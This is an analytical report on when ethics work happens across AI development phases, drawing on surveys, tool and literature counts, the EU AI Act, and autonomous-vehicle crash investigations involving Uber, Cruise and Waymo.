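The people who collect data know things about it that a table of numbers doesn't show. Suppose a data engineer at the appointments company discovers that one clinic recorded patients as absent whenever its computers failed. The warning has to pass from the data engineer to the model's builders, then to the testers, the release reviewers and finally the monitoring team. If each of these four handovers has an independent 80% chance of preserving it, the chance that it reaches the monitoring team is

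$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

The monitoring team might then see a high rate of missed appointments at that clinic and assume that its patients are unreliable.

Deng and colleagues describe a field study in which engineers had not properly recorded how they chose a model's inputs and measures. Their coworkers then found the evaluation results ambiguous and struggled to explain what the model did. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had looked into models that nobody fully understood any more because the original developers had left.

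Reorganisations have a similar effect. The intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Ethics staff who rely on persuasion can lose relationships they have spent months building. Reorganisations also make managers less likely to be around when a product fails, which lowers $s$ in the calculation above.

Responsibility can be lost in a handover even when the information is passed on. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how roles, teams or levels of management can share responsibility until nobody is answerable for a harmful result. When Morley and colleagues asked who in a company should make sure that products are ethical, 24% of respondents said everyone involved. Only 13% thought the executive team should share the responsibility, even though executives control the budget and the launch date.

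Poor records affect all engineering, so they do not prove that companies neglect ethics in particular. A missing note about the clinic's computers would make the predictions less accurate as well as less fair. But poor records may hinder ethics staff more than the product team, because ethics staff usually come from outside the team and cannot rely on memory.

### Responsibility split between suppliers

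Handovers between companies are harder still, because the people involved may never meet. The appointments company might buy its patient data from one firm, adapt a model from another and sell the finished system to a clinic. Each company would see only some of the phases. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed engineers and described AI development as a chain of separate modules, in which people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere. Similarly, a manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey wrote that the company built what its clients asked for and that "we cannot control the end usage".

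*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, the supplier may not know that it has created the risk, or the risk may arise only when the parts are combined. The model's developer might reasonably regard predicting attendance as harmless, and the maker of the clinic's booking software might see nothing wrong with double-booking in itself. Patients without cars are worse off only once the clinic uses the two together.

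If harm occurs, each company can blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment and notes that poor records make it hard to find out who could fix the problem.

These arguments explain why ethics work could be missed between phases, but they do not show how often this happens. The engineers' attitude may also be a realistic response to having no control over other companies' products. Splitting the work can also help, since a large supplier may be able to afford tests that a small clinic could not.

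### Start-ups and large companies

Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to support ethics work. In one of the studies they review, people at small businesses and start-ups knew they should check their models for bias but were too busy keeping their companies in business. A start-up is also unlikely to have a dedicated ethics team, so if its engineers don't raise a problem during design, there may be nobody else to raise it before release.

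Small companies do have one advantage in that they can share information more easily. A manager at a company with fewer than five workers told Baldwin and colleagues that it was easy to keep everyone up to date. The person who notices a fault in the data may also build and test the model. In a large company, specialists can catch problems that a product team has missed, but they may not hear of the product until it comes up for review. The director who had never consulted the fairness team argued that a small team could not keep auditing all of a large company's products.

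Baldwin and colleagues also compared companies by size. Among people with experience developing AI, those at companies with one to five employees and those at companies with more than 100 were the least familiar with ethics principles, but the differences between sizes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The researchers suggest that the smallest companies lack resources and that large ones leave ethics to policy teams, but they did not test either explanation. The same two groups were also the least familiar with governance initiatives, such as the EU's AI Act, and these differences between sizes were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

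Familiarity is a poor measure of how much ethics work a company does, especially if specialists do most of it. The survey's top size category, more than 100 employees, is also very broad and includes about 46% of all participants. It groups a company with 150 employees, which may have neither a start-up's easy communication nor an ethics team, with one that has 100,000.

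## How tools, customers and law favour some phases

Tools, customers' requests and legal duties usually come from outside the product team, and all of them can affect when the team does ethics work. For example, an engineer who wants to check a trained model for unfairness can download a free toolkit, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, but a manager deciding whether to build the model at all will find much less ready-made help.

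### Tools by phase

Kuehnert and colleagues found their 226 tools mainly by searching two academic databases and going through earlier reviews. Of these tools, 82 (36.3%) had some evidence in their own documentation that people could use them or that they worked. The numbers below come from the published percentages for these 82.

| Phase | Share of validated tools | Tools (of 82) |
|---|---|---|
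| Value proposition | 17.1% | 14 |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% | 27 |
| Data collection | 50.0% | 41 |
| Data processing | 53.7% | 44 |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% | 49 |
| Testing | 47.6% | 39 |
| Validation | 51.2% | 42 |
| Deployment | 23.2% | 19 |
| Monitoring | 26.8% | 22 |

Tools cover about 3.6 of the nine phases on average, so the shares add up to 362%. Only three of the 82 tools address both value proposition and monitoring. Two of those, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, address all nine phases.

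Kuehnert and colleagues applied the label "validated" generously. A made-up case study or a test of the code was enough, and model cards qualified with two hypothetical examples. However, a tool counted as unvalidated if its only evidence came from someone else's later study. They report 151 unvalidated tools, but their total and their percentage (63.7%) both imply 144.

The concentration of tools in the middle phases has been attributed to the tasks being technical and to researchers preferring technical tools. The intended users fit this explanation, since 78.0% of the validated tools address developers' work and only 18.3% address the work of an organisation's leaders, who usually decide what to build. Convenience probably matters too. A researcher can test a new training method on a public dataset, but testing a monitoring tool properly requires a live system and a company willing to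 share it.

The count may understate the tools available for monitoring, because Kuehnert and colleagues included only tools made specifically for responsible AI. A bank that uses ordinary monitoring software to compare error rates between groups of customers is doing ethics work with a tool they did not count. Ordinary tools are less useful for ethics work in the value proposition phase, because a standard business case covers costs and revenue but not who might get hurt.

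A phase can also get regular attention without many dedicated tools. In the small driving survey, ethics came up most often during monitoring.

### A count that puts monitoring first

Research on fairness seems at first to follow a different pattern. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) sorts 95 studies, nearly all of them from 1,722 search results, by the phases of two lifecycles, one for software in general and one for machine learning. A study could appear under several phases.

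| Software lifecycle | Studies | Machine-learning lifecycle | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 | Problem definition | 6 |
| Design | 24 | Data collection and preparation | 25 |
| Implementation | 46 | Model development | 31 |
| Testing | 38 | Model evaluation | 28 |
| Deployment | 7 | Monitoring and model retraining | 34 |
| Maintenance | 9 | | |

Monitoring has more studies than any other phase of the machine-learning lifecycle, but deployment and maintenance have very few in the software lifecycle. Nepomuceno and Petrillo list the studies in each category by number, so readers can check the overlap. Of the 34 monitoring studies, 30 also appear under testing and only 11 under deployment or maintenance. Only 13 of the 38 testing studies appear under model evaluation, where most people would expect to find them.

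Nepomuceno and Petrillo seem to have counted much of the research on testing finished models as monitoring. They do not define monitoring in their description of the machine-learning lifecycle, but they define "post-processing" as anything after training. Fairness researchers normally use that term for adjusting a trained model's outputs.

For example, swapping a man's name for a woman's to check new hiring software is testing, because no employer has used the software yet, but a broad enough definition of monitoring could include it. The 11 studies (12% of the 95) are therefore a better estimate than the 34 (36%) of how much research covers the period after release.

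How studies are classified also affects the count for the early phases. Six of the 24 design studies do not appear anywhere in the machine-learning lifecycle. Nepomuceno and Petrillo list all six among the studies of systems that do not match real-world requirements, a problem teams often create when they define the task. If these six counted as problem definition, the total for that phase would double to 12. If all 24 design studies counted as early work, its share would be a quarter. Early work is therefore less rare than the figure of six suggests, though still much less common than building and testing.

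### What practitioners write about

The studies in that mapping are largely academic, with little company involvement. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) gives a view closer to industry. It draws on 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles found through Google. Of the 686 short passages extracted from them, 202 concern how to manage fairness requirements during a project. These are the five largest categories.

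| Subject | Passages | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and reducing bias | 55 | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 31 | 22 |
| Data practices | 30 | 19 |
| Requirements and policy | 14 | 10 |
| Fairness testing | 9 | 7 |

Training methods appear in many more passages than monitoring does, but in almost the same number of texts. One likely reason is that there are many named techniques for reducing bias in a model, and people who write about one tend to list several.

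These categories are also broad. "Model training" includes reweighting data before training and adjusting outputs afterwards. The monitoring category includes a passage about keeping logs for a specified period, which reads more like a legal duty than a description of what a team does.

Biased or unrepresentative data is the most common explanation for unfairness in the texts, with 112 passages in 36 texts, compared with 48 passages about model design. Yet only 30 passages describe data practices as a way to manage fairness. Part of this gap comes from counting reweighting as training rather than as a data practice. The gap is also consistent with the fact that an engineer working alone can apply a training technique, while collecting better data takes money and other people's help.

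None of this shows what teams do. A consultant may recommend a method that no client has used, and the search terms were more likely to find texts that use the words "fairness" and "requirement".

### What leading AI companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines whether leading AI companies' research deals with systems before or after deployment. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Filtering by keyword and then with a language model left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model sorted each into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each received credit in proportion to its number of authors.

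The companies' safety research was concentrated in two categories, alignment and testing, which Strauss and colleagues consider mainly pre-deployment work. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts. They found 67 such papers from the companies and 217 from the universities, or 4% and 6% of each group's papers on generative AI. (The paper also contains a lower set of totals, which would make the shares about 5% and 7%.)

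These percentages are based on each paper's topic, not the project phase it studies. A laboratory test of a model's advice to clinicians would count even if no clinician had used the model, while a study of real customers misled by a shopping assistant might be left out if its abstract lacked the right words.

The finding about the two categories also partly reflects how they were defined. The alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name, so the model could not record that a paper in it dealt with a released product. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models examine the testing papers more closely. The models classified roughly 15–35% as dealing substantially with issues after deployment, and left many papers unclassified.

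Studies can place bias in different phases, which affects their results. Strauss and colleagues call it a deployment-stage issue, while Nguyen and colleagues place most methods for reducing it in training. A paper on training a less biased model could therefore count as deployment work in the first study and training work in the second.

Strauss and colleagues are probably right that research on systems in use is scarce, since risks after deployment consistently made up a small share of the companies' research. They suggest that companies have commercial reasons not to publish research on harm from their products. Commercial reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because the universities' share was only slightly higher. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outside researchers lack access to the companies' usage logs and incident reports.

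Published papers are a poor guide to a company's internal work. The dataset excludes system cards, and a company that monitors its products carefully but keeps the results private would appear to neglect monitoring.

### What customers ask for

If a customer asks for it, a company may do work that its engineers could not otherwise justify. Deng and colleagues describe two studies, by Schor and colleagues (2024) and Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025), in which work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customer demand for it became visible. They also review a 2025 study by Habiba and colleagues, in which German practitioners named client demands as one reason for their formal requirements on explaining models.

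Which phases a customer affects depends on what the customer wants. A school authority might buy the essay-marking software only if it gives a reason for each mark and the company reports error rates for pupils who learned English later. The first condition affects design, because a model that outputs only "pass" or "fail" cannot meet it. The second requires a fairness test before anyone signs the contract, and if the error rate is 30%, the team may have to return to data collection or training. After the sale, teachers' complaints can lead to more monitoring.

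Neither condition makes the company ask whether software should mark essays at all, because a school authority that is negotiating a purchase has mostly decided that it should. This probably limits how much customers can encourage ethics work in the earliest phase. They can even discourage it, as with the client who wanted AI to extract details from leases although a practitioner thought the project should stop.

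Deng and colleagues distinguish customer demand from the argument that ethics benefits a company in the long run. A signed contract brings in money soon, so a manager can fit it into quarterly goals more easily. But the buyer is often not the person at risk. For example, a school authority pays for marking software, but a pupil who receives the wrong mark has no contract with the company.

Customers may also have different priorities from the people who build the system. A 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, summarised by Deng and colleagues, found that the American public prioritised transparency, accountability and privacy more than AI practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of performance. If buyers resemble the public, their requests may lead to more explanations and privacy checks, but not necessarily more comparisons between groups.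 None of these studies measures how often customers make such requests.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires work at particular phases. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in education, employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Essay-marking software would normally fall into this category.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The first of these determines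 which systems are high-risk, so duties elsewhere in the Act that apply only to such systems presumably have little practical effect until that section applies.

The AI Act Explorer, an online guide to the law, lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping among the requirements for high-risk systems. *High risk requirements*, an unofficial summary, covers assessment and registration before a sale. The last column below matches these duties, and the separate duty to monitor systems after sale, to the seven phases of the driving survey. The matching is approximate and not part of the Act.

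| Duty | What the company has to do | Main phases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks, and keep reviewing them | All seven |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Examine how it chose and prepared its data, and look for bias and gaps | Design, training |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the system and its tests before sale, then keep the description up to date | Design to deployment, with later updates |
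| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Design and building, for use in monitoring |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Show that the system meets the requirements | Testing, before deployment |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enter the system in an EU database | Before deployment |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Monitoring |

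Risk management has the widest reach. The official introduction to the Act, quoted in the AI Act Explorer's *Recital 65*, describes it as a process "planned and run throughout the entire lifecycle". The appliedAI Institute's *Risk management system*, a guide for engineers, interprets it as continuous evaluation rather than a one-time condition for permission to operate. Risk management also covers the risks of using a system beyond its intended purpose. The essay company would have to consider early on what happens if a school uses the pass marks to decide who may stay on, and reconsider the question if teachers report this happening.

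The record-keeping duty links design to monitoring. If nobody designs the essay-marking software to store which version of the model marked each essay, the company cannot later find the pupils affected by a faulty update.

The Act's bans affect projects at an even earlier phase than its duties for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that from 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. A company planning an app for this purpose has to abandon the idea, however well it tests the model. The ban therefore puts legal pressure on the value proposition phase, where Kuehnert and colleagues found the fewest tools.

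The Omnibus may also make fairness testing easier by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. That removes one obstacle to comparing error rates between groups, but a company still has to obtain the data, and people may not want to give it.

The company must finish its documentation, assessment and registration before the system goes on sale. This shared deadline could delay work until the end of the project, even though risk management is supposed to begin much earlier. A team that starts its documentation two weeks before launch will have to reconstruct decisions it made a year earlier.

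### Whether regulation changes practice

The fair lending units at American lenders review a model's variables during design, and they are some of the clearest evidence that law can create ethics work at a particular phase. Black and colleagues did not compare these lenders with similar companies not covered by fair lending law, but it is hard to see why a company would set up such a unit without a law to comply with.

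AI law has so far affected companies largely because they anticipate it. Deng and colleagues report many studies in which companies wrote internal policies, created roles and set aside resources because they expected regulation. Practitioners also use the risk of breaking future rules to persuade their managers, which works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others and often mentioned EU rules, particularly the data protection law GDPR. But greater awareness is only weak evidence that their products differ, and European companies may differ from others in ways unrelated to law.

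The main objection to regulation is that it produces paperwork. Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that satisfy a rule without changing what the company does. They cite the legal scholar Edelman's work on American anti-discrimination law. The law was ambiguous, so employers set up formal personnel procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good conduct even where practices had not changed. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues think it may already be emerging in responsible AI.

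Suppose the essay company chooses model A, with its 30% error rate for pupils who learned English later. The team could write in its file that it considered bias, consulted two experts and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Or it could record the 30% error rate, switch to model B, which makes fewer of these errors, and explain why it accepted slightly lower overall accuracy. Both files might have every box of a template filled in, but only the second describes a change that helps pupils. According to *High risk requirements*, only biometric systems and some safety components must be assessed by an outside body, so the essay company would probably judge its own file.

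Strict rules can also discourage people from thinking beyond them, as the healthcare developer in the 2019 Finnish interviews believed. But documentation can still be useful, because a written error rate gives an inspector, a customer or a new employee something to question. Without it, they might never learn that the company had a choice between two models.

Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they identified. How far the AI Act requires this will depend largely on the technical standards that explain how to comply with it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them. If a standard requires only an account of how the team considered bias, the essay company could keep model A and still comply. If it requires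 error rates for each affected group and a reason for accepting them, the company will have to confront the 30% before it sells the software.

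## How autonomous-driving companies handle ethics through safety engineering

Companies that build self-driving cars have to decide how much danger to expose other people to. Their engineers make many of these decisions when they set speeds, braking limits and test routes, and they usually call this work safety. Two well-documented crashes, involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, show what such decisions can lead to.

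### From a test route to a public service

Engineers first define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the car may drive itself. They list hazards and estimate how badly each could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. Simulation lets them try thousands of dangerous situations without risk. They use dummies on a closed track to check that the real car behaves like the simulated one. Then they test on public roads, at first with an employee in the driver's seat.

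The company compiles the results in a safety case and starts its service with a few cars in a small area. Remote staff help cars that get stuck. If the company finds a safety defect after release, it recalls the cars. A recall for a software fault often just means sending the cars an update.

| Step | What the company decides | Ethical question |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Roads, speeds, weather, light | Which neighbourhoods live with the risk? |
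| Hazard analysis | Which situations the car must handle | Whose mistakes should the car allow for? |
| Simulation and track tests | Which people and movements to include | Do the tests cover children and wheelchair users? |
| Road tests | When to start, and how many employees sit in each car | How much risk can a company impose on people who never agreed to take part? |
| Safety case | What counts as acceptably safe | Safer than which drivers, and for whom? |
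| Staged release | When to add cars and places | How much evidence is enough before more people are exposed? |
| Remote assistance | How many cars each employee helps, and who has the final say | Who answers for a wrong instruction? |
| Crash reporting | What to tell regulators, and when | Will the company disclose its own mistakes? |
| Recall | Which faults need one, and whether cars keep driving until then | Who bears the risk while engineers work on a fix? |

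Some of these decisions divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. Suppose a car is passing a row of parked vans and a child could run out at a distance of $d$ metres. If the system reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop in time only if its speed $v$ satisfies

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2\times 7} \le d.$$

If the engineers assume that a child will appear at least 10 metres ahead, the car can drive at 32 km/h and still stop in time. If they assume 15 metres, it can drive at 41 km/h, but it will hit a child who runs out at 10 metres at about 30 km/h. The assumed distance may be a single number in the software, but increasing it saves the passengers a little time and puts the extra risk on the child.

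An expert group advising the European Commission treated such choices as ethical questions. *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021) presents the 20 recommendations that the group's 14 members delivered in 2020. They include setting clear standards for testing on open roads, reducing inequalities in vulnerability among road users, and using principles of risk distribution to manage dilemmas.

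### What academics and companies write about

*Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) compared academic papers with companies' own documents. The researchers selected 238 papers through a database search and screening. For the industry, they started with the 66 companies that had permits to test in California in June 2020 and found 86 usable documents from 29 of them. They read these texts for 21 ethical issues, taken mostly from a review of AI ethics guidelines, and checked their reading with a keyword search.

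More than half of the papers mentioned the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the driving version, a car has to choose whom to hit. None of the company documents described such a dilemma. The closest statement came from Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no passengers. Nuro said its vehicle could put people's safety ahead of its cargo in an unavoidable collision.

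Safety and cybersecurity came first in both sets of texts. Many companies also wrote about sustainability and human oversight, but none addressed fairness or discrimination, although a car that detects children less reliably than adults has a fairness problem as well as a safety problem. Companies write these documents for investors, customers and regulators, as Martinho and colleagues acknowledge, so the omission doesn't prove that their engineers ignored fairness. It does suggest that the companies didn't think those readers needed to hear about it.

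The documents express several ethical positions in technical terms. Mobileye, an Intel company, wrote that a car should slow down enough near an obstruction to avoid hitting a child who emerges from behind it. Companies disagreed about whether remote staff should be able to overrule the car. AutoX allowed it, while a document that Martinho and colleagues attribute to companies including Mercedes-Benz and Intel left the final decision to the vehicle.

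Companies also wrote a lot about blame. Mobileye proposed mathematical rules that define a dangerous situation and the proper response to it, and claimed that a car following them would never cause an accident. Clear rules can speed up investigations and give engineers something to test. But a car that is not to blame can still hit someone it could have avoided, such as a pedestrian crossing illegally.

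### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the crash to decisions about software, staffing and management. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually good evidence because the investigators had the car's data and video as well as interviews.

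Uber had limited the system to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, and it allowed testing at night. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber's software could detect pedestrians, but its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard, because it trained the operators who supervised its cars to watch for jaywalkers. The operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

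The car's sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

At that point, Uber's decision to delay hard braking mattered. Uber was worried that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was reasonable, since other vehicles had already rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months (the NTSB does not say why). Uber's engineers therefore made the system wait one second before braking hard, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake hard. If not, it would sound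 an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The engineers had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to $j = 5$ m/s³. Starting from no braking, a car with this limit loses the following speed in $t$ seconds:

$$\Delta v = \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5\times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ m/s, or about 8 mph}.$$

By this rough calculation, the car would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39 even without the one-second wait. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that setting and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at roughly 23 mph, a speed that a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The limit, which looks like a matter of smooth driving, could therefore have made more difference than the delay.

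Uber's modified Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while its own system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its standard system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation's track test also found that the system would avoid a dummy or slow the car significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the braking conflict, so both problems could have been solved earlier.

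Without these protections, safety depended on the operator. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one so it could run more cars. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. People are bad at watching for rare failures in automation that usually works, so Uber had good reason to expect this problem.

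Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. After the crash, the division created a safety department separate from its development teams, put a second person back in each car, and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

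The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Testing the software with one dummy crossing away from a crosswalk might have revealed the problem before the car drove in Tempe. A company that concluded only that it needed more attentive operators could overlook the need for such tests.

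### Cruise and what it told regulators

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal, throwing her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent with California's utilities commission. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

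Exponent concluded that the first impact "may not have been avoidable" and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it. Cruise made a stronger claim in a blog post about the findings, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her".

The car had been designed to make an emergency stop after a serious collision but to pull over after a less serious one, because a stationary car in traffic is also dangerous. The sensors that located the impact barely detected the woman, and the system wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car. It therefore tried to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

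One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, not because the system had recognised a person underneath. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and checked before driving on. A rule to stay still after any contact with a person would probably have prevented the dragging, but it would also lead to more blocked lanes after harmless bumps.

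Remote staff were another possible safeguard, but the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening, as Fortune (2024) reported.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. According to Cruise's own inquiry, the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the original collision. They planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", and they expected officials to ask about the dragging. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise staff did not describe the dragging to them.

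The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, received the full video that afternoon. It also required written reports covering events before, during and after a crash.

| Report to NHTSA | Who prepared it | Did it mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| One day after the crash | A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging, with approval from a senior lawyer and the communications director | No |
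| After ten days | The same paralegal, with no sign that a lawyer reviewed it | No, it stated that there were no updates |
| After thirty days | A wider group including the chief legal officer, at GM's urging | Yes |

The second report went wrong partly because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of the pedestrian, but the paralegal took this as the answer to both questions. This resembles other cases of information lost between teams, but it does not explain the first report, because the senior lawyer who had to approve it had already recognised that the dragging was important.

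Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to the more serious charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was to last three years. The admission to prosecutors is better evidence about the false report than the conclusions of lawyers Cruise had hired, although companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial.

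California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA also required a plan for better crash reporting, according to CarPro. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Rules and practice since then

When the NTSB reported on the Uber crash, American companies could choose whether to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment. Sixteen had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes, and Cruise's reports did not meet this requirement. In June 2025, an amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. The extra time could make reports more complete, but neither deadline prevents a company from deliberately omitting information.

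Voluntary standards now cover some of the gaps in Uber's work. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as those caused by software that was not designed to handle jaywalkers. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published an outline of its safety case, whose main claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five further claims support it: that the trucks drive well, handle faults safely, improve over time, withstand misuse and attack, and come from a trustworthy company. Engineers have to back each claim with evidence. Aurora completed the case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, in April 2025 and began service. A few weeks later, it put a person back in the driver's seat at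 the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora did not consider this necessary for safety.

The word "acceptably" leaves room for an ethical choice. Compared with human drivers, a fleet could halve injuries to its own passengers and injure more pedestrians, yet still cause fewer injuries in total. This would count as a success in a safety case based only on total injuries.

A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, raises a similar question about who bears the risk. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some of them after the company updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo kept driving. In December,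 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars through a software update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

Waymo reported no injuries from these incidents and argued that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, taking them off the road might have put more people in cars driven by humans. But the benefit of keeping them on the road would have been spread across the city, while the risk from this fault fell on schoolchildren. In deciding whether to restrict its hours, Waymo made an ethical choice about the operational design domain, the first step in the safety process, after its cars were already in service.

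The EU's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to separate rules, so its duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and data governance, do not apply directly to AI safety components in cars. The EU has to take most of these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. For now, a manufacturer needs approval under vehicle safety law, which for fully automated driving includes a check of its safety management and test results. Carmakers therefore face outside review before they sell a car, while a company selling essay-marking software can usually assess its own compliance.

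### Ethical choices under engineering names

These cases support part of the idea that ethics comes up late because engineers call the early work safety. The Uber engineers who delayed emergency braking were weighing the danger of a false alarm against the danger of missing a pedestrian. This was ethics work, even if they did it badly, but they could easily have seen it only as safety work. The ethics would be much harder to overlook in a crash report, because the report describes an injured person.

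But some early choices were not ethics work, even under another name. The NTSB describes Uber's move to a single operator as an operational decision, and found that the company had not adequately managed the risk of software that did not expect jaywalkers. In these cases, the harm followed from decisions that nobody had examined closely enough. Replacing the word "ethics" with "safety" in surveys would reveal more of the early ethics work done as safety engineering, but it would still miss these decisions.

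Thinking in terms of "safety" can also narrow what engineers look for. They may more readily ask how many people a car will injure than which people it will injure, or whether those people agreed to take part in a test. Fairness is absent from 86 company documents, which is consistent with this explanation, although those documents date from 2020 or earlier.

Uber and Cruise are known in detail because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often other companies neglect early decisions. The driving survey by Hladikova and colleagues can't show how often this happens either, because respondents who gave different answers about design may have been doing the same hazard analysis when only some of them called it ethics.
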